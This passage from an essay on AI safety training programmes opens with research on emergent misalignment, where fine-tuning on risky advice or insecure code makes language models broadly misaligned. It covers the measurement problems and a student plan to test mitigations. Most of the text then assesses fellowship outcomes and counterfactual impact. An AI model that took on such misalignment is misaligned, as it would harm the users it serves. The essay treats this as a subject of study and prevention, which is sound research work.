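Only two models showed the effect with both seeds. Three others showed it with just one, so someone who trained one of these models once could have reported that it was vulnerable or that it wasn't, depending on the seed. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the misalignment came late in training. In five of the seven cases where it appeared, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. They conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable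 result of training for too long.

This doesn't refute the work on small models, because the main comparison used insecure code, which has weaker effects than bad advice. But small models don't always respond to bad advice either. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports six models, made by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B-IT on each of the three sets of advice. Only the Qwen3-8B model trained on financial advice became clearly misaligned, in 18% of its answers (±8 percentage points). Half of the training data was ordinary conversation, which the researchers thought had suppressed the effect in the other five.

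The measurements have problems too. Schreiber and Goldstein note that Betley and colleagues chose their eight questions after seeing which gave interesting results. The misalignment rate was 20% on those questions, compared with 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites research showing that the rate for the same answers changes substantially with a different judge or different cut-offs. It also says that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability, so it pairs each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one.

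A control meant to be harmless can itself produce misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a study of open models in which the control, insecure code with an educational purpose, produced significantly more misalignment than the original model had. The rates were well below 1%, so a student would need thousands of answers to detect the effect.

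Emergent misalignment is arguably a better choice of topic now, because there are specific disagreements that a careful person could help settle in three months.

### Which step to try first

Suppose a student wants to know whether ordinary conversation in the training data really prevents emergent misalignment. All six models in *Activation Oracles* had it, so she would train the same kind of model with and without it. Her plan has two risky steps:

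- Step A is to produce the effect in a small model. It takes one week and fails half the time.
- Step B is to build a way of scoring answers that she trusts. It takes four weeks and fails a fifth of the time.

She needs both, and she can work on the scoring first if she likes, because she can practise on the misaligned models that Turner and colleagues released. If she starts with A, she always spends one week and has a 50% chance of going on to spend another four:

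1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 weeks.

If she starts with B, she always spends four weeks and has an 80% chance of spending one more:

4 + 0.8 × 1 = 4.8 weeks.

The chance that both steps succeed is 40% in either order. But by starting with A she finds out sooner, on average, if the project won't work.

In general, let a step take t weeks and fail with probability q. Doing A before B saves time when

t_A + (1 − q_A)t_B < t_B + (1 − q_B)t_A,

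which simplifies to

q_A / t_A > q_B / t_B.

She should therefore start with the step that has the highest chance of failure per week, which is A (0.5, compared with 0.05 for B). The rule works for any number of independent steps, because swapping two neighbouring steps doesn't change the expected time spent on the others.

*Research as a stochastic decision process* (Steinhardt, 2018) argues that researchers should do whatever is most informative per unit of time. It warns that starting with the easiest or quickest part of a project, as many people do, is often counterproductive. They may work for weeks on the easy parts before discovering that the hard part is impossible.

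The calculation above assumes that she learns whether a step has failed only at the end of it. If problems can turn up at any moment, the failure rate, −ln(1 − q) / t, is a better measure. It is about 0.69 for A and 0.056 for B, so the order stays the same. The two formulas can disagree when the steps are closer in risk, but then the order doesn't matter much. A rough guess at the probabilities is good enough when one step is ten times as risky per week as the other.

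A long step often contains a short test that the student can do first. Suppose one day of scoring 50 answers by hand would expose half of the ways B could fail. That day has a 10% chance of ending the project and takes a fifth of a week, so it scores 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5, as high as A. She should do it in the first week and leave the rest of B for later.

### A 12-week plan

The full experiment needs four training sets:

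1. risky financial advice
2. the same advice plus an equal number of ordinary conversations
3. the same advice plus an equal number of sound answers about money
4. sound answers about money only

Comparing the first two shows whether conversation helps. The third shows whether any harmless data would do, and the fourth is the matched control. With three seeds for each, she has 12 models to train. She can train adapters for an eight-billion-parameter model on one gaming graphics card, so the cost should be modest.

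| Week | Work | Decision at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look for earlier answers to the question. Score a released misaligned model and read 100 of its answers. | Do the judge's labels agree with hers? |
| 2 | Train Qwen3-8B on the risky advice and on the sound advice, with one seed each. | Does the effect appear? |
| 3 | If it does, repeat with another seed. If not, try Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. | Continue, or change the question? |
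| 4–6 | Train and score all 12 models. | Does conversation make a difference? |
| 7 | Use a second judge, other cut-offs and a wider set of questions. Make the answers in the training sets equally long. | Does the result survive? |
| 8 | Try one extension, such as the medical advice. | Stop experiments, whatever happens. |
| 9–10 | Write the paper. | Is any claim stronger than the data? |
| 11 | Ask another student to rerun the main result from the code. | Does it come out the same? |
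| 12 | Correct the draft, release the code and make a poster. | Where to submit it? |

The work in week 1 is also useful if the effect never appears in her own models, because it will have shown that her scoring finds misalignment in models that have it. A reader then can't easily blame the scoring for the negative result, which would still make a reasonable thesis or workshop paper.

She also has to decide how many answers to collect. If a share p of n independent answers is misaligned, the usual 95% margin of error is about

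1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

For a rate of 18%, the 95% margin of error is plus or minus 7.5 percentage points with 100 answers and 2.7 with 800. Several answers to the same question are not fully independent, so the true margins are wider. More answers from one model also don't reduce the uncertainty caused by differences between training runs. If a student can add either 800 more answers from one model or two more training seeds, the seeds are usually the better choice.

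Either outcome would be useful. If conversation prevents the effect with every seed, developers have an easy precaution to test on bigger models. If it makes no difference, something else must explain why five of the six models in *Activation Oracles* barely changed, perhaps that those models are resistant.

A master's student with 25 weeks could follow the same plan, add a second model family and have time to change the question once. A bachelor's student might do better to leave out the sound answers mixed with risky advice, skip the extension and finish after the checks in week 7.

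Real projects rarely go this smoothly. *Chasing Emergent Misalignment, Part 2* describes a project in which emergent misalignment was hard to produce and the template that formats conversations had bugs, and which eventually switched to studying how to detect misalignment early. Changing the question was sensible after the first step failed, but the new question needs its own literature search. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study that had already detected emergent misalignment during training from changes in a model's weights, although only in models with about seven billion parameters.

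### What the programmes offer

SPAR's list for spring 2026 has 137 projects, most with more than one subject tag. Thirty-two are tagged alignment, 22 international governance, 20 evaluations and 19 mechanistic interpretability, and 13 are about biosecurity. People who want to do alignment research therefore have plenty to choose from, but a place on an AI safety programme doesn't necessarily mean an alignment project.

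Two of the projects are about emergent misalignment itself. Jonathn Chang and Lionel Levine, at Cornell, wanted to measure it with a method they use to compare models' values. Damiano Fornasiere and Mirko Bronzi, at the nonprofit LawZero, wanted to know whether it can spread in conversation. They were especially worried about guardrail models, which monitor other models for bad behaviour and might pick it up from the text they read. Their question could suit a short project well, since a student can put two existing models in conversation without training either.

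Pranjal Garg, who has applied to several such programmes, sorted the projects of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp by theme this month. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg suggests that fellowship projects are senior researchers' bets on what will matter, so applicants can learn something about those researchers' views from the projects they propose. But a mentor may offer a project because it is next on their agenda, whether or not a beginner can finish it, so applicants should still ask how soon the first experiment would produce a result.

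Some companies also publish research questions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models. Among other projects, it suggests testing whether fine-tuning can improve a model's skill at defending computer systems while barely improving its skill at attacking them. A student could start with one small model and two existing tests, and either answer would interest people who release open models.

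A common worry is that short programmes steer the whole field towards questions with quick answers. If mentors offer only projects that a fellow can finish in three months, and employers then hire people with finished projects, researchers may neglect slower questions even if they matter more. Fellows may also come to think that good research always produces quick answers.

MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists 34 streams in the empirical track and six in theory for winter 2027. Four of the six theory streams also appear in the empirical track, and only the Alignment Research Center's and Richard Ngo's are in theory alone. Theory therefore makes up six of the 36 streams across the two tracks, or about 17%, which fits Mikhail's estimate that more than 80% of the field's researchers do empirical work. Fellowships may have contributed to the field's empirical focus.

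MATS's longer placements, the extension and the residency, should make room for slower work. But fellows have to earn a place in the extension at around the end of the first 12 weeks, and someone whose question shows no sign of progress by then risks being turned down. It is safer to split a slow question so that the first part gives a small result of its own. For instance, a student interested in how training data shapes a model's values over a whole training run could begin by fine-tuning a few finished models.

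### What coding agents change

Coding agents have made some student projects too easy. If the original team released its code, data and models, an agent can do most of the work of rerunning the experiment. Harvard set a version of the emergent misalignment result as an entry assignment within months of the original study, and agents have improved a great deal since. Running an existing benchmark on five more models is also too little work for a project now, though either task is still a good way to spend the first week.

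Interpretability has moved in the same direction. In an earlier SPAR round, Georg Lange's team built agents to explain individual features inside a language model (patterns that respond to particular concepts), much of which people used to do by hand. For spring 2026, Lange proposed agents that would explain whole circuits, which are groups of features working together, and then suggest experiments to test the explanations. A student planning to spend the summer labelling features would need a more ambitious project.

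In the 12-week plan, an agent could write nearly all of the code for weeks 2 to 6, so training and waiting for a GPU might take longer than programming. The student could use the time she saves to test more models and seeds. Schreiber and Goldstein scored more than a million answers from 13 models, and with enough compute credits a student could now attempt something nearly as broad, which would be much more useful than another result from one model and one seed.

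Agents also make it easier to fool oneself. Suppose that conversation in the training data has no effect at all, and an agent tries 20 independent variations of the experiment overnight. If each has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

When an agent runs experiments overnight, the results will usually include something that looks exciting. The student can guard against false positives by writing down the main comparison before the agent starts and by repeating any unexpected result with new seeds. This was good practice before agents existed, but someone who could run only three experiments a week had fewer chances to be misled.

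Students still have to learn when to distrust a result. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), for example, experiments at first seemed to show that a handful of good examples could undo emergent misalignment almost at once, but this was mostly due to the length of the responses in the training data. When the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the meaning the same, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could push the models into misalignment and back again repeatedly. An agent could have run the first experiment and graphed the results faster, but somebody still had to look at the data and ask why some of the answers were so much longer than others.

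## Where graduates end up working, and what the programmes caused

MATS advertises that about 80% of its alumni who graduated before 2025 work in AI safety or security. In its advert for the summer 2026 round, MATS added that around 10% of alumni had co-founded safety start-ups. Some alumni are hard to trace, and many would probably have gone into AI safety without a fellowship, so an applicant can't infer from the 80% figure that a fellowship would give her an 80% chance of a job in the field.

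### What MATS alumni reported

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four rounds, and 72 of them (46%) responded. Of those 72, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control (limiting the damage a misaligned model could do). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) was working on AI capabilities (making models more powerful).

MATS originally described five alumni as working on capabilities but later cut the list to three, because the other two hadn't finished the programme in the study period. One of the three worked on "alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", another was on Anthropic's pretraining team, and the third was at an incubator for start-ups meant to make AI safer. Two of the three answered in September 2024, too late for the statistics, so the percentage covers only one person. The list also mixes different kinds of work, since a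 critic of AI companies would probably object to the pretraining job but might not object to the incubator.

"Independently" is also a broad category, which can include both someone with a generous grant and someone doing research while looking for a job. One respondent had spent years applying for safety jobs and found short-term grants too stressful. Of the respondents, 54% had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first interview. Among those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer.

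The bigger problem is the people who didn't answer. If 72 people are 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 in total. The two alignment categories contain 78% of the 72, or 56 people. In general, suppose a share r of alumni answer a survey and a share s of those who answer do alignment work. If none of the others do, the true share is rs. If all of them do, it is

rs + (1 − r).

With r = 0.46 and s = 0.78, the true share could be anywhere from 36% to 90%.

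| Alignment work among the 85 who did not answer | Share of all alumni doing it |
|---|---|
| None of them | 36% |
| Half as common as among respondents | 57% |
| As common as among respondents | 78% |
| All of them | 90% |

The two limits are 1 − r apart, here 54 percentage points, whatever the respondents say. MATS could have narrowed the gap only by getting more replies or by looking up the people who didn't reply. For jobs and internships, excluding independent researchers, the limits are 22% and 76%.

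People who have left a field have less reason to fill in a survey about it, so the true share was probably below 78%, but it would be surprising if none of the 85 were doing alignment work.

A smaller follow-up had less encouraging results. MATS reached 18 of the 36 fellows in its 2024 extension about five months after it ended. Sixty-one percent were working full-time on AI safety. Six were independent researchers, four were doing PhDs, one was at a technical safety organisation, and three had no work or funding. Most fellows in the extension had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who planned to do so and succeeded. One person got a technical job at a frontier lab, but not on safety.

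These people were looking for work in the second half of 2024, and the labs have hired many people since. Still, the follow-up shows how broad "working on AI safety" can be. It includes independent researchers without an employer, and might include PhD students whose theses touch on the subject.

### Why the 2025 survey does not settle it

The later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 responses, and MATS gives employers for 106 of them, grouped by latest round. Multiplying each round's percentages by its number of people gives 101 of the 106 (95%) at an AI safety organisation and 86 (81%) at a frontier lab, so at least 81 people must be counted in both.

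Some overlap makes sense, since a person on a lab's safety team could fairly count as both. But all 18 respondents from the latest extension are listed as working at a frontier lab, though most had probably only just started the extension. Perhaps the column included fellows whose mentors worked at a lab.

The written summary doesn't match the table either. It gives the share at AI safety organisations as "50–80%+", but the lowest figure for any round in the table is 83%. It also says that alumni credited MATS with connections and a stronger CV more often than with skills, but skills were the most common answer. This survey is a poor basis for estimating how many MATS alumni work at frontier labs.

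### Six hundred LinkedIn profiles

Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* uses LinkedIn profiles rather than relying on replies. It covers 647 past and current participants in nine fellowships. MATS accounts for 218 of them and GovAI, a governance fellowship, for 118. The others are from ERA, Pivotal, Talos, Apart, PIBBS, Tarbell and IAPS. Several of the fellowships train people for policy work, and Tarbell trains journalists, so the results cover much more than alignment research.

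Clay found that about 80% were working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. When commenters were surprised that the share was so high, Clay explained that AI safety work had not been formally defined and was judged partly by eye. Clay also estimated that 4.5%, about 30 people, were at frontier labs but not on a safety team.

Looking people up also misses some alumni. Clay could find only those who mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn, and estimated that they were at most about half of the total. Someone who has gone back to ordinary software engineering has less reason to mention the fellowship. If the profiles cover exactly half of alumni, the same calculation as before gives limits of 40% and 90%.

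Clay was somewhat reassured that MATS's own figure is also about 80%. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a third of the profiles belong to MATS fellows and neither figure is based on a strict definition.

### Other programmes, courses and PhDs

Kairos runs SPAR and also supports student groups through a programme called Pathfinder. In what it calls a shallow retrospective, Kairos identified around 80 people who had gone on from its programmes to full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations. By its own count, SPAR's autumn 2025 round alone had 309 participants, nearly four times as many. A low percentage would not mean that SPAR had failed, because Kairos may have missed some people and many participants are students who aren't looking for a full-time job yet.

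The Anthropic fellowship leads to jobs more directly. Anthropic reports that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company to work full-time on AI safety. It matters which cohorts this figure includes, because the programme has grown so fast. Anthropic planned for 10 to 15 people in the first cohort and has since taken more than 200, some of whom had probably not finished when it calculated the figure.

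Later figures may also be harder to interpret. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists some tracks outside safety for January 2027, so some of the fellows who get jobs may never have worked on safety.

BlueDot Impact tracked the careers of everyone it accepted onto its 2022 alignment course, which was online and not part of a degree. *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* reports that BlueDot accepted 342 people and judged that 18 of them were already working on AI safety. In early 2024 it searched for all 342 online and also sent a survey. It found 123 working roughly full-time on AI safety, or 36% (BlueDot gives 37%). This method is better than a survey alone because anyone BlueDot couldn't trace stays in the total and counts as not working in the field.

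University courses cannot offer prospective students job data this good. The surveys at Harvard and in Japan collected students' opinions at the end of the course but did not track which jobs they took. It would be too early to learn much from the Harvard class anyway, since about half were undergraduates and the course finished only a year ago. Effective Thesis tried to count changed research careers rather than jobs.

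Most of the dedicated PhD schemes are too new to show where their graduates end up working. York's and the Cooperative AI Foundation's began in 2024 and 2025. The Future of Life Institute funded its first students in 2021, and even they may only just have finished. Figures for AI PhDs in general would be a poor substitute, because most people who get one never intended to work on alignment.

PhDs also complicate the figures for fellowships. Four of the 18 people MATS reached after its 2024 extension were doing PhDs. A fellowship can immediately count a fellow who starts a PhD on alignment as a success, but nobody will know for years whether she becomes an alignment researcher.

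### Whether a frontier-lab job is a success

People can agree on where fellows went and still disagree about whether the fellowship did any good. A commenter on Clay's article asked how many fellows had gone to frontier labs, which the commenter described as the companies creating the risks, and how many of those worked on capabilities. A respondent in *Survey of AI safety* described most existing fellowships as internship programmes for the labs, which they thought was fine but not enough.

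The case for counting these jobs as successes is that the labs build the models that most need aligning. Hiring managers told MATS that nobody can learn from outside a lab how to put safety techniques into its products. It would be odd to call one alumnus in the 2024 survey a failure of the programme. This person planned to pause a PhD to join Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic, which creates misaligned models to study them, and hoped to contribute to safety work directly, influence the company's policies, learn how a frontier lab does engineering and save some money.

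Critics reply that a company can use safety work to make its products more attractive, and that a researcher who joins for safety may move to another team later. The Future of Life Institute seems to take this worry seriously, since it requires PhD fellows who soon join such a company to donate half their pay. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* acknowledges a stronger criticism, that the field has done more harm than good so far, for instance by drawing attention to how profitable AI could be.

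In 2023, MATS estimated that one safety researcher offsets five to ten capabilities researchers. This is a guess about something very hard to measure, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact number. In Clay's data, about 80% of fellows work in safety and 4.5% work at labs outside safety teams. For the harm to cancel the good, each person in the smaller group would have to do

0.80 / 0.045 ≈ 18

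times as much harm as each safety worker does good. Some of the 4.5% presumably work on things like security or policy, so the real multiple would have to be higher still.

That calculation won't persuade someone who thinks safety teams at frontier labs are harmful. Clay's 80% includes people on those teams, and Clay doesn't say how many. But most of the 80% work at nonprofits, so at least 40% of fellows do safety work outside the labs. At worst, nearly all the rest of the 80% would be on lab safety teams, and a critic would then think the programmes had done about as much harm as good.

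The disagreement is therefore mainly about lab safety teams. The two most important questions are whether their work changes what a company does or mostly helps it sell its models, and who would have had the fellow's job otherwise. A fellow who takes a job that someone else would have done equally well adds little, whether to capabilities in a pretraining job or to safety in a safety job.

Programmes could make the argument easier to settle by publishing separate figures for graduates who join lab safety teams, take other jobs at labs, or do something else. Readers could then count the outcomes they consider successes.

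### People who were coming anyway

At the end of its June 2026 round, ARENA reported that six of its 26 participants had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety. All six had their offers before the course began. ARENA had also found in spring 2025 that most participants with job offers already had them at the start and came to get better at those jobs.

Eight of the 26 ARENA participants came to the programme from AI safety work or fellowships. One of ARENA's two main selection criteria is how likely an applicant is to go into AI safety rather than AI development in general. So a high share of alumni working in AI safety partly reflects good selection.

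Six participants were being considered for jobs when the course ended. ARENA calls two of these cases counterfactual placements because they began as a result of the participants being in its London office, although neither person had been hired yet.

ARENA probably has more effect on how fast people learn. Participants estimated that learning the material alone would have taken them about 9.6 weeks, compared with five on the course. One of them thought the main benefit was instead the structure and motivation "for it to actually happen". If that is common, some participants would never have learned the material without the course.

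The counterfactual effect of a programme is the difference between what happened to its trainees and what would have happened to the same people without it. Comparing trainees with rejected applicants doesn't measure this, because the two groups were different to begin with. Let Y₁ be the share of trainees who end up in alignment, Y₀ the share of those same trainees who would have done so without the programme, and R the share of rejected applicants who do so. Then

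Y₁ − R = (Y₁ − Y₀) + (Y₀ − R).

The first bracket is the effect of the programme and the second is the effect of selection. Suppose 80% of trainees and 50% of rejected applicants end up working in alignment. If 70% of the trainees would have done so without the programme, the programme accounts for 10 percentage points of the gap and selection for the other 20. Nobody can observe Y₀ directly for trainees, so every evaluation has to estimate it.

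Of the 105 additional people working on AI safety in 2024, 85 had said in their 2022 applications to BlueDot's course that they wanted to. The other 20 had either planned a different career or made no plans, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not be in the field without the course. The course cost about £440 per student, or roughly £150,000 in total. That is about £1,400 for each of the 105 people, or £7,500 each if only the 20 are counted.

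Twenty could be too high, because public interest in AI grew enormously between 2022 and 2024, and some people who started with no interest would have become interested without a course. BlueDot also admits that in 2022 it didn't know who attended the sessions or did the reading, so a few of the 20 may hardly have taken part.

It could also be too low. People often don't do what they say they want to do, so some of the 85 might have given up without the course. BlueDot also believes it helped them find useful work sooner. Getting someone into the field a year early is a benefit, but a count made five years later would not show it, because the person would have been there by then anyway.

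80,000 Hours makes a rougher estimate for BlueDot's courses as a whole. They have reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full-time in AI safety. 80,000 Hours argues that if the courses made each of those people around 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot would be responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an illustrative assumption, and is lower than BlueDot's own judgement about 2022, which would credit the course with up to 20 of the 123 people, or 16%.

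### How AI Safety Camp was assessed

AI Safety Camp commissioned a more careful attempt, Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*. Arb looked up 101 people from three online camps and checked what they had published before and after, leaving out publications from the camp project itself. Twenty-one had published something on AI or AI safety afterwards and nothing before.

Arb then examined those 21 more closely and removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight people, about 8% of the 101, who had plausibly changed course after the camp.

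A survey of all the camps gave much less certain results. Of the 249 participants, 24 (about 10%) answered. Four of them (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them into alignment research, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. Depending on how the others would have answered, the camp could have been pivotal for anywhere from 1.6% to 92% of all participants.

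Arb Research estimated, with 70% confidence, that 5–10% of participants become researchers because of the camp. The estimated cost per new researcher depends heavily on this share. With 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, each new researcher would cost between $6,000 and $60,000. If the true share were 1.6%, the range would be $37,500 to about $190,000.

Holton and Yagudin, who wrote the assessment, disclosed that Arb's two directors had attended the camp, and that both directors and the camp's organisers were invited to comment on the report before publication. The report uses one of the directors as an example of a typical researcher the camp produced. Holton investigated independently and had expected to find almost nobody whose career the camp had changed. His surprise at finding several is mildly reassuring, but the crucial step was still a judgement about eight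 people's motives, based on their public records.

### Asking people what influenced them

Trainees know things about their own careers that no outsider can find out, so it is reasonable to ask them what effect a programme had. Adding up their answers is less reasonable, because the total can hide large differences between them. In MATS's 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Those two words mean very different things, and the combined figure doesn't show how many respondents chose each.

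Whether a programme made a difference can depend on which outcome is considered, as Marius Hobbhahn's career shows. Asya writes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that somebody handed him a book about superintelligence in his first week at university in 2015. He then took a master's degree and began a PhD in machine learning to prepare for safety work, and was already doing safety research on a grant when he joined MATS in 2023. MATS clearly didn't cause him to enter the field, but it may well have caused Apollo Research to exist, as he believes. A count of alumni working in AI safety would miss that effect.

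In 2023, Coefficient Giving, which pays for many of these programmes, surveyed 329 people who were doing important work on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, and asked them to name the four biggest influences on their careers. Sixty percent named something Coefficient Giving was funding. University groups were named most often, by 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours, by 20%. Only 2% named MATS, and 2% named the online AI safety course that BlueDot now runs.

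MATS was young and small in 2023, so its 2% would probably be higher today. But the ranking fits the rest of the evidence, which shows that most people choose the field before they reach a selective fellowship. Student groups may have more influence than fellowships on what people work on, while fellowships have more effect on how well or how soon they do it.

Coefficient Giving worked backwards from people's careers, so it didn't survey students who joined a university group, went to a few meetings and then went into other work. Nobody can therefore tell from the 25% how often joining a group leads to a career in the field. That would require following students forward from when they joined. The same person can also be counted by several programmes. Someone who took BlueDot's course, then ARENA, SPAR and MATS could appear in four lists of successes, and if each programme takes full credit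 for that career, the field will seem to have gained four researchers instead of one.

Self-reports can also reveal harm, which job counts do not. When MATS asked alumni about negative effects, most mentioned none. One thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their old job, another had strained their relationship with a PhD supervisor by leaving for a while, and a third felt that MATS had slowed down their interest in the field. One respondent would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, and was less than 70% sure that this was a good thing.

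### Comparing applicants on either side of a cut-off

The best evidence would come from people who nearly got a place and people who nearly didn't. If a programme gives applicants a score and admits everyone above a certain line, those just above and just below it should be very similar, and any difference in their later careers is probably due to the programme. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Kidd has said he would prefer an independent analysis of MATS to an internal one, and this is what such an analysis might look like:

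1. Before the round begins, the programme fixes how it will score applicants, and records every score and decision. Selectors must not be able to push a favourite over the line afterwards.
2. The evaluators take a narrow band of applicants on each side of the cut-off. They check that the two groups had similar degrees, publications and experience of AI safety when they applied.
3. After a fixed time, say two years, they find out what everyone in both groups is doing. Whoever classifies the jobs shouldn't know who got a place. They look up people who don't answer, for the reasons above.
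4. They estimate the jump in outcomes at the cut-off, allowing for the fact that higher scorers tend to do better anyway.
5. They correct for people who turned down a place or got one later.

For step 4, let S be an applicant's score, c the cut-off, and D equal 1 for people above it and 0 for people below. Let Y be 1 if the person is doing alignment work two years later and 0 if not. The evaluators fit

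Y = α + τD + β(S − c) + γD(S − c) + ε.

The β and γ terms let outcomes rise with the score at different rates on each side of the cutoff, and ε is everything else that affects a career. The goal is to estimate τ, the sudden change in outcomes at the cutoff.

Step 5 matters because an offer and a place are not the same thing. Suppose 75% of the people just above the line end up in alignment, compared with 60% of those just below. If 90% of the first group took part, and 20% of the second got in from the waiting list, the effect of taking part is

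(75 − 60) / (90 − 20) ≈ 0.21,

or about 21 percentage points for the people whose participation depended on which side of the line they fell.

MATS used a score to decide which applicants reached the last stage of its summer 2026 round, but comparing applicants just above and just below the cut-off is unlikely to detect the programme's effect on whether people work in alignment. Mentors ranked about 8% of applicants near the cut-off, and MATS made offers to two-thirds of those, so passing the cut-off raised an applicant's chance of an offer by only about five percentage points. Even if MATS made people 30 points more likely to work in alignment, the difference at the cut-off would be 1.5 points. Detecting that reliably would take roughly 17,000 people on each side, about eight times as many as applied.

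The waiting list provides a better comparison group. Comparing the 63 people on it in that round with the 63 who only just got offers could detect a difference of about 25 percentage points, before any correction for people on the list who later got in. Four rounds of the same size could detect a difference about half as large. The streams rank their own applicants and use different standards, so evaluators would have to compare people within each stream, and some streams have only a few candidates.

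A lottery among the applicants MATS finds hardest to separate would be simpler. MATS would probably lose little by it, because it is much better at rejecting weak applicants than at ranking strong ones. Only chance would then separate those admitted from those rejected, so the two groups could be compared without modelling the scores. Applicants might dislike this, but some already miss a place for reasons that have little to do with their ability.

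Either method would compare MATS with whatever rejected applicants do next. Kidd has described many rejected applicants as very proficient, and some already have experience of safety research. If most of them get into another fellowship, the two groups could do equally well even if fellowships help a great deal. Equal outcomes would still be useful for applicants to know about, because they would mean that missing a place at MATS matters less than it feels.

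The results would also apply only to borderline applicants. The strongest applicants might succeed anywhere, or might gain the most from a good mentor. If a fellow gets a job that a rejected applicant would otherwise have had, the comparison counts both the fellow's gain and the applicant's loss, although the field still has the same number of researchers.

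## Whether trainees, supervisors or jobs are in short supply

Training another alignment researcher helps only if the field can use one. MATS thinks it can, and its advert for summer 2026 called the risk from unaligned AI one of the world's most urgent and "talent-constrained" problems. MATS has since moved to three rounds a year to train more people.

Others point to the number of people already in training. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of posts on hiring and training, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026. It concludes that the field has plenty of young researchers entering it but too few senior ones to supervise them, and that it also lacks operations staff, grantmakers and people who know how governments work. Its author had been involved in AI safety for only four months and warned that much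 of the evidence came from MATS and Ryan Kidd, so both sides rely partly on the same interviews.

### Researchers or everyone else

Supporters of more training can accept that senior people are scarce and still make their case, because senior researchers start out as junior ones. If one trainee in 20 becomes a research lead, and nobody can tell in advance which one, getting ten leads means training about 200 people. Employers also ask for research skills more than any others, according to *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026), which covers AI safety and security vacancies on 80,000 Hours' job board from March 2023 to March 2026. Research skills were among the main requirements in 43% of the vacancies, and policy skills, the next most common, in 24%.

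Critics of the current programmes reply that nearly all of them train researchers, so people are selected for research ability even when the jobs need other skills. Someone who narrowly misses a research fellowship might be outstanding at running an organisation or dealing with politicians, but could easily conclude that research was the only way into the field.

The critics give the example of two applicants for a senior job managing people. One did a research fellowship, became a researcher and then a research manager. The other took a business degree, managed people at a tech company and discovered AI safety in mid-career. The critics worry that employers will think the applicant who did the fellowship is more committed to safety, even if the other has made just as much effort to get involved.

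An experienced hiring manager replied that they would pick the former fellow, but for a different reason. They had taught researchers to manage people adequately, but could not teach a career manager enough about the technical work to decide what the team should do first. A mathematician and former civil servant agreed, and had once tried to teach technical skills to non-technical people at an effective altruism organisation, all of whom dropped out.

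This is convincing for jobs that involve choosing between research projects, but less so for a chief of staff, who mostly keeps an organisation running. Of the 349 leadership vacancies on the job board, 52% listed management as a main skill and only 8.6% listed research. The board names only the most important skills for each job, so some of these leaders probably also need technical knowledge. Few seem to need a researcher's training.

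People who want to work on policy also have more help than the critics claim. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* counts roughly 15 to 20 governance fellowships and guesses that several hundred people finish them each year. Future leaders have much less help, perhaps because nobody knows how to teach leadership and strategy well. Organisations are also wary of beginners in operations, because a badly handled contract or payroll can harm everyone who works there, while a weak research project mostly wastes a mentor's time.

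Some programmes have begun to train founders and field-builders (people who run training programmes, advise on careers and so on). MATS added a track for them in autumn 2026. Astra's field-building track had only two fellows in the first half of the year, and a separate programme, the Generator Residency, has now replaced it. These numbers are tiny compared with 2,000 research fellows.

### What acceptance rates can show

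People on both sides point to how hard the fellowships are to get into. The best-known figures don't all measure the same thing.

| Programme | Acceptance rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 5.7% | Offers as a share of all 2,203 applicants |
| SPAR, autumn 2025 | 13% | People who applied to 1–2 projects and got one |
| SPAR, autumn 2025 | 20% | People who applied to 3–5 projects and got one |
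| SPAR, autumn 2025 | 33% | People who applied to 6–10 projects and got one |
| Anthropic | 1.6% | A second-hand figure, from over 2,000 applications |

Larkin takes the Anthropic figure from a roadmap on LessWrong. It would mean about 32 fellows per 2,000 applications. Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows in total, so the figure probably describes a single cohort. The 20% rate often quoted for SPAR covers only people who applied to three to five projects.

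A low rate could mean that good people are missing out because there are too few places. It could also mean that most applicants aren't ready, or that the same people are applying everywhere. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same five fellowships, and each fellowship has 50 places. Every fellowship receives 1,000 applications and reports a rate of 5%. But if the places all fill and nobody takes two, 250 people get in, which is a quarter of the applicants. In general, if everyone applies to n programmes that each fill a share a of their applications, the share of people who get a place is

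n × a.

Real applicants behave somewhat like this. yeedrag, who applied to several programmes at once, recommends working hard on the general MATS application, because most fellowships ask similar questions and applicants can reuse their answers.

According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026), about 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied in an earlier round. MATS received about 7,000 completed applications over its last five rounds up to summer 2026, but these must have come from considerably fewer people. Mentors ranked 15.2% of the returning applicants and 6.2% of the first-timers, so for some people a rejection delays a fellowship rather than ruling one out. Some returning applicants had presumably learned more in the meantime, and people with little chance may not have tried again.

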